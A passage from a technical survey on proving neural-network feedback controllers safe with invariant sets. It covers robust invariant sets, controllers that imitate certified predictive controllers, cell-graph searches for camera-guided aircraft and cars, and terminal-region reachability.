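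On the lane-keeping problem, with a network of the same size, finding the inside set took 0.35 seconds for a grid of 32 by 32 cells and 3.81 seconds for 1,024 by 1,024. On the coarser grid, this was roughly a thousand times faster than the MILPs, although the computers were different.

A harder test involves an agent that moves through a turbulent flow in two dimensions and has to stay within a square. A tanh network with three layers of 256 neurons models the flow. The agent can add a velocity of up to 0.5 in each direction. The times are again for the inside set alone:

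| Cells per side | Cells in total | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 million | 79.5 s |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 245.1 s |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 2,056.3 s |

The undetermined band became visibly thinner with each refinement, but Ye and colleagues do not report its area. The last refinement quadrupled the number of cells and multiplied the computing time by more than eight, so further gains in precision would take much longer to compute, even with two state variables. Their method doesn't yet allow for disturbances. A related approach records which cells can lead to which others and then searches the resulting graph.

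### One more check for a given controller

To show that a particular network π keeps the plant in a control-invariant set S, one must also prove that π always gives the plant a suitable input. This is the ordinary one-step check that f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S.

The earlier computation makes the check easier. Besides the one input that proves a box belongs in the set, the method of Ye and colleagues can provide a region of inputs that work for every state in the box. A verifier then only has to show that the network's outputs on each box lie in that box's region. The boxes and their input regions form a bridge in the sense of Zhou and Tripakis, and the half of the proof about the plant is already complete. If the check fails on a box, the result is inconclusive unless the tool finds a state that leaves S, because other inputs may still work for some of the box's states.

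In the scalar example, the network fails the check on [−4, 4] because it keeps the next state in the set only when the current state is at most 3.33. Continuing the outside-in iteration with the network's own inputs brings the upper end of the set down towards 2. From states above 4, no controller with inputs of up to 2 can keep the plant safe. From states between 2 and 4, this network fails but a better one would succeed, so retraining could help.

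Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a safety filter, which replaces the network's output whenever it would take the state outside [−4, 4]. At x = 3.5, the network's output of −1 would lead to 4.25, so the filter can replace it with −1.25, which leads to exactly 4. With the filter, the plant stays in [−4, 4] forever. This guarantee depends on the filter as well as the plant model, and it no longer holds if the filter fails or someone switches it off.

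## Robust invariant sets and networks that imitate a certified controller

The invariant sets in the previous section assume a model that predicts the next state exactly. A proof for a physical system needs a robust invariant set, which the state, once inside, never leaves despite bounded disturbances. Such a set can also be used to certify a network without searching for a new set. If the network closely imitates a controller that already has a robust invariant set, the difference between the two controllers counts as a disturbance, so the set is invariant under the network too.

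### The smallest and the largest robust invariant set

Add a disturbance to the scalar example:

x+ = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w, with |w| ≤ d.

In the section on resizing, we tested intervals for d = 0.25 and d = 0.4. The same check shows that, for any d below 0.5, [−c, c] is robust invariant if c is between 2d and 2 − 2d. The smallest robust invariant set is therefore [−2d, 2d], and the largest one inside the safe states is [−(2 − 2d), 2 − 2d].

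At d = 0.5, both sets equal [−1, 1]. For larger d, no robust invariant set exists inside the safe states. A constant push to the right increases any state at or above −2 by at least d − 0.5 per step until it passes 5, and a constant push to the left drives any state below −2 past −5.

The largest set shows which initial states are safe. With d = 0.1, the loop is safe if it starts at 1.8 but not if it starts at 1.9. The outside-in iteration approaches this set if each round keeps only the states that stay in the current set under every disturbance.

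The smallest robust invariant set shows how precisely the controller can hold the plant. A constant disturbance w between −d and d drives the state towards 2w, so every closed, non-empty robust invariant set inside the safe states must contain [−2d, 2d]. With d = 0.1, this interval is [−0.2, 0.2], so no initial state could be proved safe if there were an obstacle at 0.15.

### A series for linear loops

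For a stable linear loop x+ = Ax + w, with w from a bounded set W, the smallest set has an explicit formula. Write P ⊕ Q for the set of all sums of a point in P and a point in Q. A state that starts at 0 can be anywhere in W after one step, anywhere in W ⊕ AW after two, and after s steps anywhere in

F(s) = W ⊕ AW ⊕ A²W ⊕ … ⊕ Aˢ⁻¹W.

The terms shrink because the loop is stable. Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998), in *Theory and Computation of Disturbance Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, studied the limit of this series, which is the smallest robust invariant set. In the scalar example, A is 0.5 near the resting point, and the series d + d/2 + d/4 + … sums to 2d.

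A computer can add only finitely many terms, and the partial sum is usually too small to be invariant. In *Invariant Approximations of the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set*, Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005) make the partial sum invariant by enlarging it. They find a number of terms s and a factor α < 1 such that AˢW fits inside αW, and then divide the partial sum F(s) by 1 − α.

The enlarged set is the sum of the terms in F(s), each scaled by 1/(1 − α). One step turns each term into the next, and the last becomes AˢW/(1 − α). Since AˢW fits into αW, this last term fits into αW/(1 − α). The new disturbance adds W, and the two sum to W/(1 − α), which is the first term of the enlarged set. One step therefore maps the enlarged set into itself.

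The loop x+ = 0.9x + 0.5y, y+ = 0.5y from the section on shapes shows how many terms this can take. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on each variable. With fewer than eight terms, no α below 1 works. With more terms, the enlarged set approaches the smallest one:

| Terms | Smallest α | Largest x in the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.783 | 5.61 |
| 20 | 0.274 | 2.38 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 2.11 |
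| 40 | 0.033 | 2.03 |
| Exact smallest set | – | 2.00 |

### Why the series fails for neural feedback loops

The series works for a linear loop because the effects of separate disturbances add up, and each disturbance changes later states by the same amount wherever the state is. The loop in the scalar example is not linear. The effect of a disturbance halves at every step while the state is between −1 and 1, but grows by half at every step outside that range. For d = 0.6, the series gives [−1.2, 1.2], although no robust invariant set exists inside the safe states.

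The series is still correct if the set it gives lies entirely in the region around the resting point where the loop is linear. For d = 0.4, the set is [−0.8, 0.8], which lies within that region. For larger sets, a tool can grow a candidate from below and check it with the disturbance included, as in the section on resizing.

*A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (2025) computes robust invariant sets from over-approximated reachable sets. Its plants switch between linear laws of motion and face bounded disturbances. It also studies when such a set proves that a nonlinear plant stays within its limits and converges to a small invariant set. Unlike the other methods in this section, its method does not need a second, trusted controller.

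### Inheriting an invariant set

Let κ be a controller that engineers have already certified, and write the network as κ plus an error:

π(x) = κ(x) + e(x).

Suppose S is robust invariant under κ when a disturbance of size up to ε is added to the control input. If |e(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S, the network's output differs from κ(x) by at most ε, so the next state stays in S and S is invariant under the network. In Zhou and Tripakis's terms, the condition that u lies within ε of κ(x) connects the two halves of the proof.

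In the scalar example, let κ be the original controller and π a new network that imitates it. The interval [−c, c] tolerates an imitation error of c/2 for c ≤ 1 and 1 − c/2 above that. Once c exceeds 1, a larger interval therefore requires a more accurate imitation. The interval [−1, 1] tolerates an error of 0.5, [−1.8, 1.8] only 0.1, and [−2, 2] none.

The method also treats improvements on κ as errors. Suppose the new network returns −1.4 clip(x, −1, 1), which pushes the state towards 0 harder than κ does. It differs from κ by up to 0.4, so inheritance cannot certify a set larger than [−1.2, 1.2]. But the network's largest invariant set is [−2.8, 2.8], which is larger than the expert's.

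### Exact error bounds for linear plants

Schwan and colleagues applied inheritance to a DC-DC power converter whose states are current and voltage. Their certified controller is a tube model predictive controller. At every step it plans a path for an undisturbed copy of the plant, and a linear feedback pulls the real state back towards that path. The real state then stays in a copy of the smallest robust invariant set around the path, so the planner keeps the path far enough inside every limit for the whole set to fit. They designed the controller to tolerate input disturbances of up to 0.1.

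They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of this controller. To find the worst-case error, they encoded both controllers in one MILP. It has the network's binary variables plus one for each constraint of the planning problem, because at the optimum either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. The largest difference was 0.073, below the tolerated 0.1. The loop therefore respects the state limits from every state where the predictive controller has a valid plan, and it converges to the smallest robust invariant set. Switching to the linear feedback inside that set makes it converge to the resting point itself.

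Their other network imitated a predictive controller without a built-in margin, with a worst-case error of 0.24. They could still prove stability by showing that the planning cost falls at every step, but this required solving a harder optimization problem and gave only a very conservative inner estimate of the region where the proof holds. With the tube controller, the region came directly from the design.

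Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, extend inheritance to linear plants whose matrices are uncertain and may change at every step. Let Ψ(x) be the factor by which S must be scaled for its boundary to pass through x. The certified controller guarantees Ψ(x+) ≤ λΨ(x) for some λ < 1. An error of size ē raises Ψ(x+) by at most τē, where τ depends on the facets of S and on how strongly the input acts on the plant. S therefore stays invariant if

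ē ≤ (1 − λ)/τ.

For [−1.8, 1.8] in the scalar example, λ is 1.7/1.8 and τ is 1/1.8, which gives the exact limit of 0.1. The same argument also bounds where the state ends up. If the error is at most 0.05, the argument guarantees that the state converges to [−0.9, 0.9], while the smallest robust invariant set is [−0.1, 0.1]. The bound is loose because a single λ has to cover the whole interval, even though the loop contracts much faster near 0.

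Fabiani and Goulart certified networks for all ten of their test cases, each with two state variables. The networks had two hidden layers of only two to four neurons, and their worst-case errors were below 9 per cent of the tolerated values. Computing the error took 76 to 82 seconds when S had six or eight facets, and about 160 seconds when it had 30.

A small error can still violate the actuator's limits if the certified controller operates at a limit. Clipping the network's output to the allowed range prevents this. Fabiani and Goulart show that clipping cannot increase the error bound, because the certified output is always within the range. Schwan and colleagues report clipping the robust network's output to between −1 and 1, although the converter's input must lie between 0 and 1. Their error bound would therefore still allow inputs slightly below 0, which clipping at 0 would prevent.

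### Error bounds from dense training data

For a nonlinear plant, the planning problem of the predictive controller generally has no exact MILP encoding. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, bound the error with training data instead. Suppose the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training point, and the outputs of the controller and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance r from the nearest training point, the error is then at most

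ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r.

If the training points are dense enough, the network's imitation error stays below the error ε that the predictive controller tolerates. The set of states from which the controller has a valid plan is then also invariant under the network.

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as state variables. The controller tolerates an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. With ε₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.1531 and L₂ = 3.5, every state must lie within 0.006 of a training point. Meeting this requirement took 6,417,883 points, and the predictive controller solved its planning problem at each one. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and training limited its weights so that L₂ could not exceed 3.5.

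On 100 new trajectories, the error never exceeded 0.00086, and neither controller violated a limit. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per step on average, about 35 times faster than the predictive controller.

The experiment does not establish all of the theorem's demanding assumptions. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L₁ from finite differences at 10,000 states, so the true value could be higher elsewhere. They also estimated the invariant set on a grid. The theorem requires each state to have a training point that is close enough and in the same region of smooth behaviour of the predictive controller, which dense sampling does not guarantee. The theorem also assumes random noise and holds "almost surely", because the noise has zero probability of producing a state where the controller is not smooth. The result is therefore weaker than the MILP certificates, which cover every state in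 the region.

The predictive controller needs a margin to absorb errors of up to 0.05 together with a small external disturbance, so it has to narrow the allowed range of each concentration by about a quarter by the ninth step of its plan. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, the ranges for altitude and speed shrink by 31 and 37 per cent over 29 steps. The reactor's sampling grid has roughly 67 points along each axis, so each additional state variable would multiply the number of points by at least that factor.

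### How large the network has to be

Li and You (2026) ask in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* what network size guarantees that a sufficiently accurate imitation exists. They assume an exactly known linear plant without external disturbances, and a predictive controller whose planning objective decreases at every step. This decrease leaves room for the imitation error, so the controller doesn't need a robust design. The training targets lie slightly inside the actuator's limits, so a small error cannot push the input past them.

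The theorem gives a width and depth sufficient for a network to imitate the controller within the tolerated error. This size grows with the steepness of the controller, the size of the region and the required accuracy, and it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a double integrator with inputs between −1 and 1, the tolerated error is 0.0078, and the theorem gives a network about 666,000 neurons wide and 2,223 layers deep, with roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

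A network with three hidden layers of eight neurons, and only 177 parameters, was enough. Li and You used MILPs to prove that its error is at most 0.0009 throughout the invariant set, which covers 74 per cent of the states from which the predictive controller has a plan. They also proved convergence to a smaller set with 1 per cent of the invariant set's area. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but gives little information about the size needed in practice, and the trained network must still be checked.

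Li and You also let the tolerated error grow with distance from the resting point, because the loop can absorb larger errors further out. This considerably reduces the theoretical network size when the state has to converge to a very small set. They tested the approach on a chain of masses with 12 state variables, using networks of 77,187 parameters. With the smaller of two target sets, the error stayed within the bound at 99.4 per cent of 300,000 test states. This does not prove that the network inherits the certified controller's guarantee, because the bound must hold at every state.

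### Allowing any safe input

Inheriting an invariant set from an expert controller avoids the search for one, but someone must first design an expert with a robustness margin and a known invariant set. This approach suits networks that replace a predictive controller to save computing time. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such expert, and it may be safe because it behaves differently from one.

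A less restrictive requirement is that the network choose any control input that keeps the state in a control-invariant set, so it doesn't have to resemble a particular controller. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, a rule that gives the allowed actions in each state, and a proof that every controller obeying it is safe. They turn the envelope into a specification that a neural network verifier can check.

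Control-invariant sets can also help find faults. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) tested conventional lane-keeping controllers by starting simulations on the boundary of such a set, where a car has little room for error. These starting states tend to reveal early failures, while specially chosen disturbances reveal failures that build up over time. The controllers were deliberately poorly tuned, so their failure rates are not evidence about good designs.

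A more recent offline analysis of neural lane-keeping controllers replaces the simulations with a network verifier. The analysis turns the control-invariant set into constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier searches for a violation. It found counterexamples for three networks within minutes. A network can have such counterexamples even if it normally drives as well as a predictive controller.

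As with other one-step checks, a counterexample does not prove that the car will leave its lane. False alarms are common if the set allows for any possible road ahead at every moment but the real controller receives data on the next stretch of road. For the scalar plant with inputs of up to 2 and disturbances of up to 0.5 in magnitude, the largest robust control-invariant set without such a preview is [−3, 3], so a network that lets the state reach 3.5 fails the test. But if the controller receives the next disturbance in advance and it is −0.5, the input −2 brings the state from 3.5 back to 2.75.

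The lane-keeping analysis therefore includes the visible part of the road in the set, which reduced false alarms. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) simulates a car with and without five steps of preview in its safety constraints. From the same starting state and on the same road, the car stayed in its lane with the preview but left the lane at the second step without it.

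## Dividing the state space into cells and searching the graph

A network without a certified expert to imitate needs its own invariant set. One way to find it is to divide the state space into small cells, bound where one step of the loop can lead from each cell, and store the results as a graph. The search always ends because there are finitely many cells, and the invariant set can be any union of cells.

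### From cells to an invariant set

The construction has three steps:

1. Divide a region of the state space into cells, usually boxes of equal size, and treat everything outside the region as one more cell. Mark this outer cell as unsafe, along with every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. For each other cell c, compute post(c) and draw an edge from c to every cell that post(c) overlaps. If post(c) only touches the side of a cell, the tool can leave that edge out, because the neighbouring cell contains the same states.
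3. Remove the unsafe cells, then every cell with an edge to a removed cell, and repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

Let S be the union of the remaining cells, and take any state x in S. It lies in some remaining cell c, so F(x) lies in post(c). Since the cells cover the whole state space, F(x) lies in a cell to which c has an edge. That cell must also remain, because otherwise step 3 would have removed c. F(x) therefore lies in S. This makes S invariant, and since it contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for all time from every state in S.

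Step 3 is the outside-in iteration from the section on the largest invariant set, restricted to whole cells. Removing a cell does not prove its states unsafe, because some of its edges may exist only because the bounds are loose, or only some of its states may lead to danger.

Dividing each of n state variables into K intervals gives Kⁿ cells and requires about as many one-step computations, which can run in parallel. The number of edges depends on how far one step stretches a cell. If post(c) is up to twice as wide as c in every direction, it overlaps at most 3ⁿ cells. The search uses each edge only once, so nearly all the computing time is spent bounding the network.

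### The scalar example with six cells

Divide [−1.8, 1.8] into six cells of width 0.6, and use plain interval arithmetic with separate bounds for the plant and the network. By symmetry, it is enough to look at three cells:

| Cell | 1.5x | Network output | Computed next states | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.6] | [0, 0.9] | [−0.6, 0] | [−0.6, 0.9] | [−0.6, 0], [0, 0.6], [0.6, 1.2] |
| [0.6, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.8] | [−1, −0.6] | [−0.1, 1.2] | [−0.6, 0], [0, 0.6], [0.6, 1.2] |
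| [1.2, 1.8] | [1.8, 2.7] | −1 | [0.8, 1.7] | [0.6, 1.2], [1.2, 1.8] |

No edge leaves the interval, so it is invariant. The same arithmetic fails on the undivided interval because it pairs 1.8 with outputs from the other side of 0. Within one of these cells the output varies by at most 0.6, so the arithmetic includes a much smaller range of impossible pairs.

Dividing the whole safe interval [−5, 5] into 16 cells of width 0.625 gives some cells with edges to the outside. The first round removes the cells above 3.75, and the next three rounds remove [3.125, 3.75], [2.5, 3.125] and [1.875, 2.5]. Each round also removes the mirror-image cells. This leaves [−1.875, 1.875], about 94 per cent of the largest invariant interval. The loop is also safe from states between 1.875 and 2, but their cell contains other states from which it is unsafe.

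The six-cell graph does not prove that the state converges to 0. The cell [1.2, 1.8] has an edge to itself, so the graph contains a path that stays there forever. The loop does make this transition, for example from 1.8 to 1.7, but every trajectory leaves the cell within four steps. Such cycles don't matter for safety, which only requires that no path lead to an unsafe cell. Dividing the space into 36 cells of width 0.1 removes this cycle. All the remaining cycles lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so the finer graph proves that every trajectory ends up within 0.3 of the origin.

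### An aircraft that steers by camera

Several studies have applied cell graphs to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A camera on the wing takes a picture, which the software reduces to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. A network estimates both state variables from these pixels, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

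No known equation gives the picture for each state. A grid over the pixels is also infeasible, since even two intervals per pixel would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the camera with a second network. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images as a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a competing network cannot distinguish from the training images. The second network's inputs are the state and two numbers for variation that the state does not determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

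A smaller ReLU network was then trained to imitate this generator so that a verifier could analyze it. Connecting this network to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, of which only the two state variables need a grid. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the other two inputs. These two inputs act as a disturbance that can change at every step, so the resulting sets are robust invariant for any sequence of generated images.

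Katz and colleagues used 128 by 128 cells, covering distances up to 11 metres from the centre line and heading errors up to 30°. The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. The backward search proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little time to turn.

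A forward search through the same graph can show where the aircraft ends up. It starts with all cells within 10 metres and 10° and follows their edges one step at a time. When a step leads to the same set of cells as the one before, that set is invariant. The set stopped changing after 16 seconds, when it covered a small region around the centre line.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. For a real image outside that set, the controller may steer in a way that no edge in the graph allows for. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. This check can reveal a poor generator, but it can't prove that the generator covers every real image. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. After the first verification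 results, they narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because values near the limits often produced images with visible flaws. This was reasonable, but it reduced the set of images that the proof covers.

### Tighter edges for the same grid

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identify two sources of surplus states in this method: treating the network and plant separately within a step, and rounding to whole cells after every step.

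They reduced the first by analysing the network and plant jointly. Their first attempt, with α,β-CROWN, failed because the plant contains a tangent and the initial bounds on its input went past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They succeeded with a tool that tracks exactly how a ReLU network's outputs depend on its inputs, combined with a linear approximation of the plant and a bound on the approximation error. To reduce the rounding, they analysed two steps at once and rounded only after the second.

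| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Joint analysis, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Joint analysis, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The two-step method also needs one-step results to cover the moments in between. It took 77 times as long as the one-step method, and its extra precision made the final set about a third smaller on this grid. The precision mattered more when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells. With these larger cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from starting states within 9 metres and 10°.

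### Why frequent updates make the graph less useful

A controller that updates more often can react sooner, but less can usually be proved from its cell graph. Cai and colleagues found this with a car that has to brake before it reaches a stopped car. The state variables are distance and speed, each divided into 100 intervals, and the controller updates 20 times per second. A generator again replaces the camera, so the same restriction on images applies.

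With one-step edges, the graph search did not prove any cell safe. For example, one cell covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds up to 0.3 metres per second. A car in this cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres between two updates, which is enough to enter the next cell if it starts at the near side. The graph does not record where in the new cell the car is, so the following step can again start from the near side. After about 100 such steps, the path reaches the stopped car, having covered 60 metres in 5 seconds at speeds of at most 0.3 metres per second.

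Analysing several steps at once gives the car time to move a noticeable part of a cell before the tool rounds. Updating less often has the same effect. The table gives the number of cells, out of 10,000, for a convolutional network:

| Updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
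| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The method proves far more cells safe for the slower controller, even though that controller is slightly worse, as the second column shows. An engineer who chose the update rate by the size of the proved region would therefore pick the worse controller. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 updates per second, but its main text uses the order given here.

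*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft and proposed a remedy. For each cell, the method fits a linear function to the network and adds an interval to bound the error. A reachability tool for differential equations can then follow the aircraft for a whole time step while the controller reacts continuously, so the length of a graph step no longer depends on how often the controller updates. The method also checks that the linear function remains valid wherever the aircraft goes during the step, and enlarges the fitted region if it doesn't.

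| Updates per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The 84 per cent figure is not yet proven, because network verifiers could not confirm the error intervals for about 80 per cent of the cells. On those cells they ran out of time or crashed, even with a limit of 12 hours. They confirmed most of the remaining intervals but found a few that were about 5 per cent too narrow. Widening all the intervals by 10 per cent lowered the figure only to 83 per cent, so the result may well hold. The runs with fixed update rates used the same, mostly unconfirmed intervals.

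### Cycles in the docking problem

Mandal and colleagues tried a cell graph on the spacecraft with four state variables from the section on k-induction. They wanted to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks, which requires a graph with no cycles outside the docking region and no edges that leave the grid.

They first dealt with edges from a cell to itself. If one component of the velocity has the same sign throughout a cell, the spacecraft keeps moving in that direction and eventually leaves, so they could ignore the edge. Around zero velocity, they made the cells so narrow that the spacecraft leaves within one step. They also used a verifier to choose cell sizes that let the spacecraft reach only adjacent cells, which limited the number of edges.

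This argument does not rule out cycles through several cells. Mandal and colleagues found longer and longer cycles as they divided the cells further, and they gave up on the method. The graph alone cannot show whether a real trajectory follows such a cycle or the cycle comes from rounding. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) fully describes the trained certificates that did succeed on this task. They covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took about 5.7 hours.

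Cycles would not have prevented a proof that the spacecraft keeps to its speed limit, but the published attempt does not report one.

### More state variables and uneven cells

With 128 intervals per variable, a four-dimensional grid has 268 million cells. At the speed of the one-step taxiing computation, bounding them all would take about 96 years on one machine. Other grid-based methods have the same problem. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) uses a numerical grid to check its results for a docking model with six state variables, but not for one with 13.

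Most of a uniform grid is finer than it needs to be. In the scalar example with 16 cells, only the cells around −2 and 2 contain states both inside and outside the largest invariant interval. Halving [1.875, 2.5] three times, each time splitting the piece that starts at 1.875, produces the cell [1.875, 1.953]. Its next states lie in [1.812, 1.930], so it can stay in the invariant set. Doing the same on the left gives the invariant interval [−1.953, 1.953] with a grid of 22 cells. A uniform grid with cells as small as the smallest of these would have 128.

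After each cut, the tool has to compute new edges for the pieces and redirect the edges that led to the old cell. It also needs a rule for choosing which cells to cut, and undecided cells next to the remaining set are natural candidates. In higher dimensions, the boundary of the invariant set passes through many cells, so the number of cells still grows with dimension, though adaptive cells slow that growth.

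In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) use both uniform and uneven cells and build the graph before the network exists. Since a ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, they divide the possible linear functions into groups and compute edges for every pair of cell and group. They keep a cell if at least one group leads only to cells that they also keep.

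The method then trains a small network for each remaining cell. After each round of training, a linear program adjusts the last layer so that every linear piece on the cell belongs to a safe group, while minimizing a bound on the change in the network's output. The combined controller keeps the remaining cells invariant by construction, so it needs no separate safety check. But the graph must cover the parameters of the linear functions as well as the states, which makes it even larger.

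### Edges computed from cell centres

One can build a graph with much less computation by running the loop once from the centre of each cell and drawing a single edge to the cell where it lands. This needs no network verifier, but it can give false proofs. In the scalar example with 16 cells, the centre of [1.875, 2.5] is 2.1875, which moves to 2.28 and so stays in the same cell. The graph would therefore certify [−2.5, 2.5], although the loop becomes unsafe from every state above 2.

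To be sound, the method needs a bound on how far apart two trajectories that start in the same cell can move in one step. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, assume that the plant has such a bound, a property called incremental forward completeness. The plant does not have to be stable, but the bound must be known. The bound has one part for the distance between the two states and another for the difference between the network's outputs. The tool computes where the cell's centre lands, widens that point by the bound, and draws an edge from the cell to every cell that the widened set overlaps.

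Every state in the cell [1.875, 2.5] is within 0.3125 of the centre, and the plant multiplies this distance by 1.5. The network's output is constant across the cell, so the bound is about 0.47. The next states therefore lie in [1.81, 2.75], the same interval that ordinary interval arithmetic gives, and the search correctly removes the cell.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on an aircraft that lands using a camera, dividing each of three variables into 16 intervals. They first searched for the largest variation in the network's output the graph could tolerate, then ran a verifier to prove that the output varies by no more than this within each cell. The verifier took 76 seconds per cell on average, so all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours.

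One study modelled the camera geometrically instead of training a generator. In suitable coordinates, a ReLU network with fixed weights reproduces every pixel of an ideal pinhole camera looking at the two edges of a runway. The guarantee covers all images that this camera can produce, but the model leaves out noise and everything in view except the runway edges. The search through the graph stopped after 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the published result covers two seconds of flight. The same graph could have given a result for unlimited time if the study had worked backwards from the unsafe cells, removing every cell that can lead to them, as in the construction above.

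## Finite-horizon reachability into a certified terminal region

A graph of cells has to cover a whole region of the state space, which takes too much computation with more than a few state variables. Often we only need to prove the loop safe from one particular set of initial states, and the only known invariant set is a small one around the resting point. If forward reachability shows that the loop stays safe from those initial states until it enters the invariant set, the loop is safe from them for all time. An invariant set used this way is called a terminal region.

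### The combined theorem

Let S be an invariant set that contains no unsafe states. Start with X(0) = X₀ and compute X(k + 1) = post(X(k)). Suppose that, for some N,

1. none of the sets X(0), …, X(N) contains an unsafe state, and
2. X(N) ⊆ S.

Then the loop is safe forever from every state in X₀. Because post over-approximates, any trajectory that starts in X₀ is in X(t) at each step t up to N, and is therefore safe by condition 1. At step N the state lies in S. The loop maps S into itself, so all later states lie in S, which contains no unsafe states.

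Harapanahalli and colleagues mention this use of invariant sets, though their experiments certify only the sets. The initial states can lie outside S, and the forward analysis needs to be accurate for only N steps.

The theorem extends the stopping test for forward reachability by adding S to the list of earlier sets. The union of X(0), …, X(N − 1) and S is an ordinary invariant set, since the loop maps each X(k) into the next and the last one into S. Adding S helps when the original test never succeeds, as in the scalar example starting from [1.5, 1.9]. After six steps, the exact set is [0.05, 0.86], which lies inside the invariant interval [−1, 1] and completes the proof.

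### The number of steps and the error they allow

The upper end of the exact reachable set from [−1.9, 1.9] moves to 1.85, 1.775, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24 and 0.86. The loop therefore enters [−1, 1] after six steps, and the set then halves at every step. An exact one-step check would also certify [−1.9, 1.9], but the six-step proof also covers every subset of that interval, including subsets that are not invariant.

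Reaching the terminal region takes longer from a start closer to 2, because the distance from 2 grows by only 50% at each step. Errors also grow by 50% at each step. Suppose a tool overestimates the upper end of the computed set by ε at every step. If the upper end is d below 2, the next one is 1.5d − ε below 2, so the computed set moves towards the terminal region only if ε is less than d/2.

| Upper end of the initial set | Steps to enter [−1, 1] without error | Error per step must be below |
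|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 1.99 | 12 | 0.005 |
| 1.999 | 18 | 0.0005 |

Covering states near the edge of the largest invariant set therefore takes both a longer horizon and tighter bounds. A larger terminal region shortens the horizon. With [−1.8, 1.8], the loop needs two steps from 1.9 and eight from 1.99. The limit on the error stays the same, because the first step tolerates the least error.

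### Pieces that enter at different steps

A tool can cut X₀ into pieces and apply the theorem to each piece with its own N. If every piece enters a terminal region, not necessarily the same one, the loop is safe for every initial state in X₀.

Splitting the starting interval into smaller pieces also reduces the error. Plain interval arithmetic, with separate bounds for the plant and the network, fails on [1.5, 1.9] as a whole. The upper bound reaches 2.37 after four steps and keeps growing. If the tool first cuts the interval into eight pieces of width 0.05, the same arithmetic brings every piece into [−1, 1]. The piece [1.5, 1.55] enters after two steps and [1.85, 1.9] after six. Interval arithmetic cannot certify [−1, 1], but another method can, and it only has to do so once for all the pieces.

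Ideally, the analysis would find the set of all states from which the loop eventually enters S and stays safe until then. *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2024) builds this set by working backwards from S and expanding outward, using the same iteration that Vincent and Schwager applied to the taxiing aircraft. Analyzing pieces of the state space forward in time approximates the same set without computing preimages.

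### Where the terminal region comes from

With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, the simplest way to get a terminal region is to use standard methods for linear loops to find an invariant set inside the linear piece around the equilibrium. In the scalar example, this piece is [−1, 1].

A Lyapunov function can provide a larger region, and it also works for nonlinear plants. For a resting point x\*, this is a function V with V(x\*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, whose value falls at every step. To certify a level set, Li and colleagues choose a box B around the resting point and verify that every x in B satisfies one of the following:

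- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x) lies in B,

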